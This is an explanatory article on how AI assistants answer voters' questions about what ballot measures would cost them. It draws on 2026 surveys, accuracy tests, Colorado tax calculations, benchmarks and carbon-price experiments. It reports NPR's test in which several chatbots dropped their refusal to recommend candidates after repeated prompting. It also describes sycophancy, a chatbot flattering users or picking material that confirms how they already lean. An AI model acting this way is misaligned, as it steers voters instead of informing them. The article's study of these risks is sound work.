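# Neutrality norms for AI assistants explaining how ballot measures affect a voter personally

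## Ballot measures and the tools voters use to understand them

A ballot measure is a proposed law, tax or constitutional change that voters approve or reject directly. People also call it a proposition, an initiative or a referendum question, depending on its origin and local habit. Legislatures put some measures on the ballot, and every US state except Delaware requires a popular vote to change its constitution. Citizens can put others on the ballot in about half of the states by collecting enough signatures. Switzerland holds national votes of both kinds up to four times a year. The subjects range from rent control and school bonds to matters that most people have never had reason to think about, such as the regulation of kidney dialysis clinics, on which Californians voted three times between 2018 and 2022.

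Few voters read the proposed law itself. On the ballot they see a short title and summary, so it matters who writes them. In California the Attorney General, an elected politician, writes them, using at most 100 words for the summary and 75 for the label on the ballot. In Colorado a board of three officials decides the title at a public hearing.

Many places also publish an official voter guide. California's Secretary of State mails one to voters' homes before each statewide election. The 2024 guide ran to 144 pages, with four to five pages on each of ten propositions. A quick-reference section at the front explains in a sentence or two what a "yes" or "no" vote on each measure means. The main entry for each measure starts with the Attorney General's title and summary, followed by an analysis from the Legislative Analyst, a nonpartisan office that advises the legislature on the budget. Supporters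 and opponents then each write an argument and a rebuttal to the other side, and no official agency checks these arguments for accuracy. The full legal text is at the back.

The Legislative Analyst estimates what a proposition would cost or save state and local governments. A renter who wants to know how it would affect her own budget may find a phrase like "tens of millions of dollars annually" and have to work out the rest herself. She can ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to do this for her. A personal-impact answer is an assistant's account of how a measure would affect the person asking. Official guides can't print one for every reader, and normally only the person who asked sees it.

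### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which large numbers of voters consulted chatbots, though they were still a small minority. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from mid-October. Eight percent were using chatbots for information about the elections, which would be roughly 20 million people nationwide. According to a local news site's article, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of those users wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places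 or voting by mail. This group had only 427 respondents, so each of these percentages could be off by almost six points. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

Earlier polls had produced similar figures. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of 1,892 registered voters said in May that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The newsletter Anchor Change reported a poll that month in which 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate.

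These figures leave out people who come across AI without looking for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 62% of voters in the Caucus AI poll expected to use Google to learn about candidates. It is unclear how many political searches bring up a summary.

Voters use the tools in very different ways. A Los Angeles voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, and she then asked for progressive groups' voter guides and strategic options, ending up with advice to back the incumbent mayor. A Baltimore voter in the same article had Claude write bullet points on each candidate and checked some of the links. He finished in an hour, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election.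 In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginian spent several hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT.

People seem to rarely ask AI assistants outright how to vote. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. That is a share of all conversations, including those about recipes and computer code, so it does not conflict with Pew's figure of 8% of people. It probably also excludes the renter above, who asks what a measure does but not how to vote.

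### What the tests found

Researchers and reporters checked chatbots' election answers several times during the year, with results that seem contradictory at first. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covered ChatGPT and Google's AI search. About 7 to 8% of the answers collected in autumn 2025 contained a factual error, but the 402 collected in January and February 2026 contained none. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products and reached a more negative conclusion. McQue (2026) covered that research for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays the main figures. In October, 13.9%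 of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

Much of the gap comes from which products the studies tested. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which States United did not test, produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the larger study. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had checked those answers against answers from the website and found them comparable.

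States United's findings on completeness are the more useful ones for personal-impact answers. Even in the round where ChatGPT made no factual errors, it left declared candidates off the list in 88.9% of answers about races for governor, an omission that can mislead voters even if every name listed is correct. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers overall.

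NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots about candidates in New York on behalf of three invented voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the voter was "in a hurry", four of the five gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, according to Bot Mutiny. None gave a list to the independent, who had not revealed a side. The test was small, and OpenAI called it unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT. The difference may also have an innocent cause, since voters are easier to match with candidates on abortion and guns, which divide the parties more clearly than prices do.

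All of these tests dealt with candidates and voting procedure. The evidence on ballot measures is thinner and comes mostly from one reporter. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) describes how David Brancaccio, of the public radio programme Marketplace, used three chatbots in October to research his California ballot, in a year when the state's voters had 14 propositions to research. In Marketplace's *Should you use AI for election research?* (2026), he said Claude gave plenty of useful information about a campaign finance measure but summed it up as giving candidates more funding choices. Brancaccio, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was about the influence of big money in politics. He objected to the answer's emphasis and did not point to a false statement in it, so a line-by-line fact-check would not have caught what he objected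 to.

### Four choices behind one answer

Suppose a voter types, "I rent and earn $60,000; what does this do to me?" The measure, invented for this example, is a county sales tax of half a cent on the dollar to pay for homeless services and rent assistance. It would replace a quarter-cent tax that otherwise expires next year.

If the voter spends $20,000 a year on taxable goods, the new tax costs her $100 a year. She already pays $50 a year under the old tax, which will lapse if the measure fails. The measure therefore costs her $50 a year more than she pays now, or $100 a year more than she would pay if it failed. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, or points of comparison. The usual baseline is what happens if the measure fails. The voter never mentioned her spending, so the assistant has to ask, assume a number such as $20,000, or give a range.

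An assistant must also choose which effects to report. If a measure combines a tax with rent assistance and new services, the tax is easy to compute. The rent assistance is harder because the voter may not qualify for it, and the effect of the new services on the streets around her home is harder still. An assistant that reports only the effects it can quantify will list the cost and omit the possible benefits, so its answer will lean towards "no" even though every statement in it is true. The assistant must also decide whether to include effects on other people when the voter asked about herself.

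Even after the figure and the list of effects are settled, the same tax increase can be described in several ways. A hundred dollars a year is about two dollars a week, or less than 0.2% of her income. The measure also "doubles the tax rate for homeless services". Campaigns for and against the measure would choose different descriptions.

Last, the voter replies, perhaps with "So I should vote no?" The assistant can decline to say, ask what matters to her, set out the case on each side or agree. Agreeing is a risk because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioural effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the way a voter already leans, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." If she mentions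 that she belongs to a union, the assistant may also tailor its answer, which means changing it because of what it knows or guesses about her. Her question calls for some tailoring, since her rent and income affect what the measure costs her, but her union membership has no bearing on her sales tax.

If an assistant refuses to answer, the voter falls back on advertisements, friends or the 144-page guide, all of which also involve choices about what to include and how to word it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes a similar point in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He says that anyone judging these tools has to ask what voters would do without them, and that few would spend hours researching at the county clerk's office.

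### Three lines of research

Researchers studied most of these choices long before chatbots existed, in three largely separate literatures.

A voting advice application (VAA) is a website that asks users whether they agree with a few dozen policy statements, then shows which parties, candidates or campaigns have the closest positions. Well-known examples are StemWijzer in the Netherlands, Wahl-O-Mat in Germany and smartvote in Switzerland. Their makers have to choose which statements to include, much as an assistant has to choose which effects of a ballot measure to mention.

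A framing effect is a change in choice caused by how someone presents information. Equivalent frames state the same fact in different ways, such as "$100 a year" and "about two dollars a week." Emphasis frames stress different facts about the same thing, such as "more funding choices for candidates" and "the influence of big money" for one campaign finance measure.

A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes people's choices without forbidding any option or much altering their incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in 2008. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is the standard example. Workers can leave whenever they like, but most stay. In a chatbot's reply about a ballot measure, the order in which it lists the measure's effects and the follow-up question it offers at the end could both work as nudges.

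### Informing and steering

AI companies describe their aim much as voters would. Anthropic, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, wants Claude's answers on political topics to let users make up their own minds and not "steer them toward a particular viewpoint". ChatGPT told the West Virginian voter, "I shouldn't try to manipulate your political views or tell you how to vote."

An assistant informs a voter when it gives her relevant facts about a measure that she did not have. Her vote may change as a result. If a renter decides to oppose a tax after learning that it would cost her $100 a year, the assistant has informed her and done nothing wrong. An assistant steers a voter when something in its answer other than the relevant information changes her vote. If the renter would vote "no" after reading "$100 a year" and "yes" after reading "about two dollars a week", the wording has steered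 her, because both phrases give the same information. Steering can be unintentional. A wrong figure is a separate fault that fact-checking will catch, but an accurate answer can still steer. Experiments have shown that chatbots can sway voters in either direction.

The wording case is clear because both sentences state the same fact. Selection is harder to judge because the definition depends on what is "relevant," and people disagree about that. Brancaccio and Claude disagreed about the point of the same campaign finance measure. A supporter of the measure might have found Claude's summary fair and Brancaccio's slanted.

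## Calculating what a measure would do to one household

People may never agree on which effects of a measure are relevant, but most personal-impact answers also contain a number, and anyone who knows the household and the rules can check it. The number is the result of a subtraction:

**impact = net income if the measure passes − net income if it fails**

Both terms refer to the same household in the same year. Net income means what the household has left after paying all its taxes, including sales tax, and receiving any benefits. For the renter facing the invented county sales tax, the impact is therefore −$100 a year. The formula does not use the $50 comparison with what she pays now, though an assistant may still mention it.

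To fill in the formula, an assistant has to go through five steps:

1. Gather the facts that the rules depend on. For an income tax these are taxable income and sometimes marital status or children. Her rent matters if the measure changes a renters' credit and is beside the point for most other taxes.
2. Work out the baseline for the chosen year, allowing for any tax that is due to expire.
3. Apply the rules twice, once with the measure and once without it, and change nothing else.
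4. Subtract.
5. State the uncertainty. If the voter gave only a rough income, the honest result is a range.

### Colorado's Proposition 121

In November 2022 Colorado voters approved Proposition 121, which cut the state's income tax rate from 4.55% to 4.40%. Few measures are easier to calculate. Colorado then taxed all taxable income at a single rate, so a household's saving was 0.15% of its taxable income. For a renter with $60,000 of taxable income:

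- tax if the measure fails: $60,000 × 0.0455 = $2,730
- tax if it passes: $60,000 × 0.0440 = $2,640
- impact: +$90 a year

Even here the baseline is open to question. Colorado Legislative Council's *Proposition 121*, a draft of the analysis that the legislature's nonpartisan staff prepared for the state's voter guide, explains that existing law lowers the rate to 4.50% in some years. That rate had applied in 2020 and 2021, and the staff expected it to apply again from 2022 to 2024. In such a year the renter would owe $2,700 if the measure failed, so it would save her $60.

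The staff's table of average savings may mix the two baselines. Its heading gives the cut as 4.55% to 4.40%, but it lists an average saving of $63 for taxable incomes of $50,000 to $69,999. A cut from 4.55% would save everyone in that band at least $75, while a cut from 4.50% would save them between $50 and $70. Most of the other bands show the same pattern. The averages could also be low for another reason, such as part-year residents who owe Colorado tax on only some of their income. An assistant that copied the table would tell the renter she would save $63, while one that multiplied her taxable income by the cut in the heading would tell her $90.

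A bigger problem is that the $90 counts only her income tax. The Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR) in Colorado's constitution limits how much revenue the state may keep and requires it to return any surplus to taxpayers. A lower tax rate shrinks the surplus and therefore the refunds. The staff expected a surplus through at least the 2023–24 budget year, when the measure would reduce collections by $412.6 million. They warned that lower-income households might lose more in refunds than they saved in tax.

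Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the state paid equal refunds to each of the 3.2 million taxpayers in the staff's table. If the surplus fell by $412.6 million, each refund would fall by about $128. The renter would save $90 in tax but lose $128 in refund, ending up $38 worse off. Only people with more than about $85,500 of taxable income would come out ahead. The real outcome depended on how the legislature chose to distribute refunds.

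In years without a surplus, there is no refund to shrink, so the state has less to spend. The staff put the loss at about 2.4% of the General Fund, the main source of money that legislators can allocate to education, human services and prisons. Ben Murrey of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, objected in written comments on the draft that this made the cut look larger than it was, because the General Fund had made up only 24.9% of state revenue in 2020–21. The loss is roughly 0.6% of all state revenue. The renter can't work out from either percentage which services she would lose, if any.

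The $90 is therefore the correct income tax saving, but it is only part of the answer to "What does this do to me?" An assistant could complete the answer with two more sentences, one about smaller refunds in surplus years and one about a smaller budget in other years.

### Colorado's graduated income tax of 2026

Four years later, on November 3, Coloradans voted on their income tax again and approved Amendment 87, which replaces the single 4.4% rate with six rates from 2027 (Eason, 2026, *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87, imposing higher income taxes on top earners*). The measure was known as Initiative 195 while its supporters were collecting signatures.

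Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Initiative 195 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) lists the new rates. A taxpayer owes 3.7% on the first $25,000 of taxable income, 4.2% on the next $75,000 and 4.4% on the next $400,000. Above $500,000 the rate jumps to 7.4%, then to 7.9% above $750,000 and 8.4% above $1 million. Each rate applies only to the slice of income within its band, so the renter with $60,000 of taxable income has two slices to add up:

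- tax if the measure fails: $60,000 × 0.044 = $2,640
- tax if it passes: $25,000 × 0.037 + $35,000 × 0.042 = $925 + $1,470 = $2,395
- impact: +$245 a year

Most people know their salary better than their taxable income, which is what remains after deductions. If "$60,000" is the renter's salary and she is single, she can subtract a standard deduction of $15,750, which leaves a taxable income of $44,250 and a saving of $213.50. The deduction is the 2027 figure given in *Tax Calculator* (2026), a web page from Protect Colorado's Future, the campaign for the measure. The calculator's instructions ask for taxable income, but the box is labeled only "Annual income", so a user could easily enter her salary and get $245.

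The largest cut is $325, which a taxpayer gets once taxable income reaches $100,000. Above $500,000, each extra dollar is taxed three cents more than before, so about $10,833 of further income cancels the $325 cut. This matches the official break-even point of $510,834 cited in *5 states vote for major changes to income tax* (Marsden, 2026).

Colorado law requires a table of average tax changes for measures like this one. The table below is from Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Initiative 189 Fiscal Summary* (2026), which covers a closely related version of the proposal. Denver7's *State income tax overhaul targeting top 3% of earners* gives the same averages for Initiative 195 in the two bands between $50,000 and $200,000.

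| Adjusted gross income | Average tax now | Average change if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | $59 | −$9 |
| $25,001–$50,000 | $751 | −$119 |
| $50,001–$100,000 | $1,877 | −$210 |
| $100,001–$200,000 | $4,126 | −$298 |
| $200,001–$500,000 | $9,344 | −$325 |
| $500,001–$1,000,000 | $19,288 | −$325 |
| $1,000,001–$2,000,000 | $29,432 | +$4,954 |
| $2,000,001–$5,000,000 | $41,196 | +$15,502 |

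The staff expected Initiative 189 to raise more money than Initiative 195, so the two bottom rows may overstate what Amendment 87 costs people with those incomes.

Averages like these can't replace the household's own calculation. According to the table, people with incomes between $500,001 and $1 million get an average tax cut of $325. But under Amendment 87, a household with $700,000 of taxable income will pay $5,675 more. The table sorts people by income before deductions, and the average tax bill in that row is what someone with only about $438,000 of taxable income would owe. An assistant that relied on that row would tell this household to expect a tax cut instead of an increase.

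The answer also depends on the year. The new brackets do not rise with inflation, according to a draft of the official analysis quoted in comments by Nash Herman of the Independence Institute. The renter's income is far below the level where the higher rates start. But a household with $480,000 of taxable income in 2027, growing by 3% a year, would get a tax cut for three years and a tax increase from the fourth.

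The same ballot also offered a measure to cap the rate at 4.4%. If both had passed, the one with more votes would have prevailed wherever they conflicted, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado voters will decide on a graduated income tax initiative* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *How the Tax Measures on Colorado's Ballot Would Interact*, counted four measures that dealt with taxes or tax refunds, which could pass or fail in 16 combinations. To calculate the effect of one measure in October, an assistant had to include assumptions about the other three in its baseline, and the reader could judge the figure only if she knew those assumptions. Voters rejected the cap, according to CBS News' *Colorado voters reject cap for flat income tax rate at current rate*.

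The new revenue is exempt from the TABOR limit, so the Council's staff projected no change in refunds, and the renter keeps her $245. This avoids one difficulty from 2022. Her figure is also much more certain than the statewide one. The staff estimated that the measure would raise $1.98 billion in 2027–28, but said forecast errors could put the figure as high as $2.7 billion. They also left out the effects of the 2025 federal tax law because they lacked data.

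### Effects that resist calculation

The state will spend that revenue on schools, health care and child care, but nobody can calculate in advance how much each household will benefit, because the legislature decides each year how to divide the money. A parent who gets help with child care could gain far more than $245 a year, while the renter, if she has no children, may notice no difference. Opponents objected to this uncertainty, and Jon Caldara, president of the Independence Institute, said that "not one dime is guaranteed to any specific recipient".

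People may also change their behavior in response to a tax. Michael Fields of Advance Colorado, the group behind the rate cap, told Denver7 that wealthy residents and companies might move to states without an income tax, leaving Colorado with less revenue. Common Sense Institute's *How Initiative #195's Progressive Tax Structure Would Affect Colorado's Economy* (2026) forecast that most taxpayers and businesses would pay less but that the economy as a whole would suffer. The Council's staff were more cautious about Initiative 189, writing that total after-tax income would fall, which could reduce spending, and that the overall effect would depend on how much the state invested in public services. An assistant would have to pick a forecast before it could estimate these effects in dollars for one household, and the forecasts were part of the dispute between the campaigns.

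Another consideration is a tax's incidence, the economists' term for who finally bears it. Amendment 87 also raises taxes on company profits above $500,000. The company sends the money to the state, but the cost may fall on its shareholders, on its workers through lower wages or on its customers through higher prices. Similarly, a renter doesn't legally owe the property tax on an apartment building but may still pay part of it through higher rent. Landlords can pass more of the tax on to tenants where empty apartments are scarce.

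Household calculators usually leave all of this out. The campaign's calculator and one that The Colorado Sun built for its readers count only income tax. This favours one side, though it isn't deceptive. Reporting only the computable effects tilted the answer towards "no" on the invented sales tax, but it tilts the answer towards "yes" on Amendment 87, because the computable part is a tax cut for 97% of Coloradans and the disputed part includes most of the arguments against the measure.

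For some measures, an assistant can calculate very little. Suppose a rent-control measure would limit yearly increases to 3%. For a tenant paying $1,800 a month whose landlord would otherwise raise the rent by 6%, the cap saves $54 a month, or $648 a year. But the 6% is a guess about what one landlord would do. If the tenant moves, she may find fewer apartments for rent because some owners have sold theirs, or she may find a cheaper one because the cap covers it too. "You would save $648" is falsely precise because it depends on a guess. An assistant would do better to explain whether the measure covers her building and how much the cap would let her rent rise, then describe the possible effects on supply without a figure.

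For a sentencing measure, an assistant can't even make a rough guess at the effect that matters to a household. Contreras (2026) reported in *How Coloradans voted on the state's 14 ballot measures* that Colorado's 2026 ballot included harsher penalties for certain crimes. An assistant could divide the cost of extra prison places by the number of households and get a few dollars a year, but that would answer a question hardly anyone has about sentencing. People care about whether they will be safer, whether the punishment is fair, and perhaps what would happen to a relative facing charges. Putting a dollar figure at the top of the answer would suggest that money was the main issue.

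### How microsimulation works

Microsimulation software can calculate a reform's effect on a household's taxes and benefits more dependably than a language model working from memory. It applies coded tax and benefit rules to individual households, with and without the reform, and computes the difference. Governments and research institutes have used microsimulation for decades to estimate the cost of their proposals. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, offers a free version that anyone can use on the web or call from another program. Digital Government Hub says PolicyEngine's US model covers federal income tax, state income taxes and the main benefit programmes, and has an AI feature that explains the results in plain language.

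Programmers first translate each rule into code. They store the numbers in the law, such as rates and income limits, separately from the formulas and attach a date to each number. To model Proposition 121, a user would change one number, the Colorado rate, from 0.0455 to 0.0440 for 2022 onwards, then enter the household's details, such as its members' ages, earnings and rent. The program applies the rules in order, because many depend on the result of an earlier one, and calculates net income. It does this once under existing law and once with the changed rate, and the difference is the measure's effect on the household.

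Linking the rules together is useful when a measure affects several programmes at once. Suppose a minimum-wage measure raises a single parent's pay by $2,000 a year. She owes another $153 in payroll tax. If she receives food assistance, it may fall by about $480, because the programme withdraws roughly 24 cents for each extra dollar earned. She would then keep about $1,367 before any income tax, whereas a model covering only the wage would put her gain at $2,000.

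The same program can estimate statewide effects. It runs the calculation for thousands of households from a survey, weights each by the number of similar households in the population, and adds up the results. The basic method assumes that nobody moves, works less or raises the rent in response to the measure. It carries out steps three and four of the calculation quickly and consistently, but it has all the same limits as the subtraction.

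### How accurately AI models calculate

In July 2025 the best models were poor at this kind of work. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on 51 fairly simple federal tax returns, giving them complete information but no calculator program. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% of the returns entirely right. Models often got the rules for credits wrong, and one mistake could make every line after it wrong. The researchers concluded that the job still needed conventional code. They work for Column Tax, which makes tax software, so they had a commercial reason to think so, but their examples support the conclusion.

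Some of these errors would not matter to a voter. Models often computed the tax from percentages where the tax authority requires a printed table, which made one answer $2,789 instead of $2,792. When answers within $5 on each line were accepted, the best score rose to 51.96%. Errors also tend to cancel when one tax bill is subtracted from another to find a measure's effect. A model that overstates the renter's taxable income by $1,000 gets her 2022 tax bill wrong by about $45, but gets the effect of Proposition 121 wrong by only $1.50. Errors may not cancel if a rule has a cut-off. If a measure offered a $500 credit to people with incomes up to $60,000, the same $1,000 error could make the model leave out the whole credit.

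Models have improved greatly since then, and the newer tests are harder. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) contains 193 research questions, mostly about US corporate tax, and lets models search the web, look up statutes and use a calculator. Experts listed the points that each answer must contain. In September the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64%, and 49.22% of its answers met every point. It scored 87.97% on numerical questions, its best category, and 73.18% on questions about forms and filings. Each question took about 29 minutes and cost about $13. A renter's question about a single tax rate is far simpler, but she will expect an answer in seconds.

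DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found a similar pattern in AI agents that file tax returns. The stronger models made most of their errors on a few issues. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, made errors on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. Access to official tax documents raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the group's main metric by 7.3 percentage points.

Using the right document is especially important for a ballot measure, because the rule is new and may exist in several drafts. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Ballot Title Setting Board* (2025) includes a table for an earlier version of the graduated income tax. It lists an average increase of $341 for incomes between $500,001 and $1 million. The January 2026 table lists a cut of $325 for the same incomes. An assistant that found the older table could calculate correctly but use a proposal that was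 never on the ballot.

Benefits are harder for models than tax arithmetic. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) uses 459 scenarios about SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, whose details vary by state and sometimes by county. The best model scored 68.1% in June and 76.93% by October. Models did worse when several rules interacted, when the law had changed recently and when the answer depended on how a local office works. A measure that changed a benefit would probably involve at least the first two.

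The June study also found that models met an average of 28.2% of the experts' criteria when they had to answer immediately without web search. Web search alone raised this to 32.7%, follow-up questions alone to 52.7%, and both together to 58.4%. For benefits, at least, the first step of the calculation, gathering the household's facts, improved the answers most. An assistant that immediately gives a figure to someone who says "I rent and earn $60,000" skips that step.

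PolicyEngine's benchmark comes closest to the renter's question. *PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis, 2026) set up a comparison of five models on 100 households and 14 outputs, including state income tax, food assistance and net income. Each model worked once from memory and once with PolicyEngine as a tool. The current version, PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, tests models without tools, on households drawn from survey data and under 2026 rules. PolicyEngine also supplies the answers counted as correct, so a model that uses it as a tool can fail only by entering the household wrongly or misreporting the result, and the benchmark would not detect a mistake in PolicyEngine's code. Still, entering the household correctly is a large part of what a voter needs the assistant to do, and a saved record of the inputs would let her or anyone else repeat the calculation.

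## How an accurate personal figure changes support

A correct figure can raise or lower a voter's support for a measure, depending on what she expected. If the renter had feared that the county sales tax would cost her $300 a year, learning that it would cost $100 may make her more willing to vote "yes". If she had guessed $20, the same figure may make her less willing.

Most experiments on this deal with carbon pricing, a charge on the carbon dioxide (CO2) that comes from burning fuels such as petrol, gas and heating oil. Carbon pricing suits these experiments because hardly anyone knows their own cost beforehand, and researchers can estimate it from a few questions about how a household heats its home and how far it drives.

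### One tax at two prices

Germany has charged for the carbon in heating and transport fuels since 2021, and in January 2024 the price rose from €30 to €45 per tonne of CO2. In the weeks after the increase, Behringer, Endres and Korsinnek ran a survey for *Cost perceptions and the support for carbon pricing* (2025), with a final sample of 3,254 people. They first asked how acceptable it was to pay a carbon price, and 27% found it acceptable and 54% unacceptable.

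Respondents then guessed how much the carbon price added to their household's yearly costs. One randomly assigned group guessed for the current price of €45 and the other for €200, which some economists projected for 2027. Half of each group then saw a calculated figure beside their guess, while the other half saw no figure. Finally, everyone answered the first question again.

The researchers based each figure on details the respondent had already given. They estimated energy use from living space, household size and type of heating, and fuel use from yearly mileage. They then multiplied the resulting emissions by the carbon price to get the cost. For tenants, they subtracted the share that German law assigns to landlords.

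| | Current price (€45) | Projected price (€200) |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | €403 | €568 |
| Average calculated cost | €197 | €864 |
| Guessed too high | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Guessed too low | 35.2% | 71.6% |
| Effect of the figure on "acceptable" | +4.5 points | −7.9 points |
| Effect of the figure on "unacceptable" | −5.1 points | +9.6 points |

The €200 price is more than four times the current one, but the average guess of what it would cost was only 41% higher. Most people therefore overestimated what they were already paying and underestimated what they would pay at €200. At the current price, people who had guessed too high became more accepting when they saw the figure, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and those who had guessed too low became less accepting, by 0.23 points. The same split appeared at €200, but a large majority had guessed too low. In both groups, opinions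 changed more when the guess was further off and when the respondent had been unsure of it. Many people did not change their answer.

An assistant could give either figure to a German who asks what the carbon price costs her. Both are correct for the price they assume, yet one would probably make her more favourable to the policy and the other less. The €200 figure is weaker because it depends on a forecast and assumes she will burn as much fuel as before, although the charge is meant to make her burn less. The European trading system that was expected to bring in the higher price has also been delayed until 2028, according to Bohmann, Felder and colleagues (2026), in *Information, Justice and Public Support for Carbon Tax-and-Dividend Policies*.

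The choice of year also matters for ordinary tax measures. A natural default for an assistant is to report only the first year. For Colorado's Amendment 87, it would then tell the household with $480,000 of taxable income about its early tax cut but not the later increase.

Looking further ahead can also raise support, because some benefits come later. Binelli (2025) showed people a map of past and future changes in temperature and rainfall in their own city. The future changes did the most to raise support for climate policy, whichever party people favoured. An assistant that includes future costs in a personal answer but leaves out future benefits is choosing which effects to count, as well as which year to use.

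### Costs with and without the money that comes back

Governments can return carbon tax revenue to the public, often as an equal payment per person. Rich households burn more fuel on average, so most poorer households receive more than they pay. A figure that counts only the tax can then show a loss for a household that gains overall.

In *How Do Pocketbook and Distributional Concerns Affect Citizens' Preferences for Carbon Taxation?*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested both kinds of figure on about 3,600 people each in Germany and the United States. Some respondents learned how a proposed carbon tax would change the after-tax income of people in their own income group. For an American household earning between $56,026 and $72,000, this was a loss of $1,082.90 a year. Others saw a chart of the effects on every income group, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

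The personal figure lowered support by about half a point on a five-point scale in both countries. The chart alone had little effect, and adding it to the personal figure barely changed the average drop. Support fell most among well-off people. They had supported the tax most strongly, but once they knew their own cost, they were about as lukewarm as people on low incomes.

The researchers then asked about the same tax with a rebate for everyone. With the rebate, the American household above would gain $382.20 a year, and most people in the bottom 70% of incomes would also gain varying amounts. High-income Democrats who learned that they would still lose while most others gained became no more supportive than Republicans. In Germany, by contrast, well-off voters objected less when they also saw that people with lower incomes would benefit.

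These personal figures were averages for an income group, and Douenne, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, has shown how misleading such averages can be. Under the French version of a tax with equal payments, a quarter of households in the poorest tenth would lose more than €32 a year, while half of those in the richest tenth would lose less than €28. Location and type of heating greatly affect what a household gains or loses, so an assistant that asks only about income would tell many poor rural households that they would gain when they would lose.

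Bohmann and colleagues used individual estimates instead. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they asked 6,870 Germans about a €200 carbon price, with either 80% or 20% of the revenue returned to the public in equal payments. They showed some respondents the estimated net effect on their own household. With 80% returned, about four in five of them would gain, and seeing the estimate raised support by roughly 5 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. With only 20% returned, about 85% would lose, and seeing the estimate hardly changed average support.

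An auditor who looked only at that flat average would have missed two large changes in opposite directions. Support rose by 10 points among people who had overestimated their costs and fell by 9 among those who had underestimated them. Almost half of the respondents had given no estimate, and the figure had no clear effect on them when most of the money stayed with the state.

With the generous payments, people who had underestimated their costs did not turn significantly against the scheme. Kellner, Rütten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting public support for climate policy through information provision*, found something similar in two other German experiments. Personal feedback raised support among people who would gain from a carbon price with equal payments but had no significant effect on those who would lose. Most respondents had started with the inconsistent beliefs that they emitted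 less carbon than average and that they would lose money from a scheme that pays everyone the same.

In a Canadian study, people who saw an accurate figure for their carbon tax rebate, but not for what the tax cost them, ended up with a less accurate idea of whether they gained or lost. From 2019 the federal government returned its carbon tax revenue to households in several provinces, and about 80% of them received more than they paid. That November, a survey team showed half of 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock-up of their own tax return with their rebate on it. Support for the tax did not change, but people who saw the mock-up became more likely to think that the rebate was less than the tax cost them. The mock-up did not mention that cost, so they may have compared the rebate with an exaggerated guess. The change in belief was concentrated among supporters of the Conservative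 Party, which opposed the tax.

A similar experiment in Switzerland had a result more favorable to the policy. Swiss residents receive their share as a discount on their health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019, and 85% of respondents did not know it existed. The researchers asked half of their 1,050 respondents to fetch their insurance papers and look for it. This modestly raised support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for a higher tax.

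### Good news that people do not believe

A figure can correct a voter's mistake only if the voter believes it. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, surveyed 3,002 people in France in early 2019, a few months after mass protests over fuel taxes forced the government to freeze its carbon tax. They described a carbon tax increase of €50 per tonne that would fund a payment of €110 a year to every adult. About 70% of households would gain money, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, and only 10% approved of the plan.

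Some respondents then learned whether their household would probably win or lose, and that the prediction was right five times out of six. Among those who had expected to lose but were told they would probably win, only 12% changed their minds. Respondents adjusted their beliefs more after bad news than after good news, especially if they opposed the tax. Douenne and Fabre took this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people who dislike a policy look for reasons to keep disliking it.

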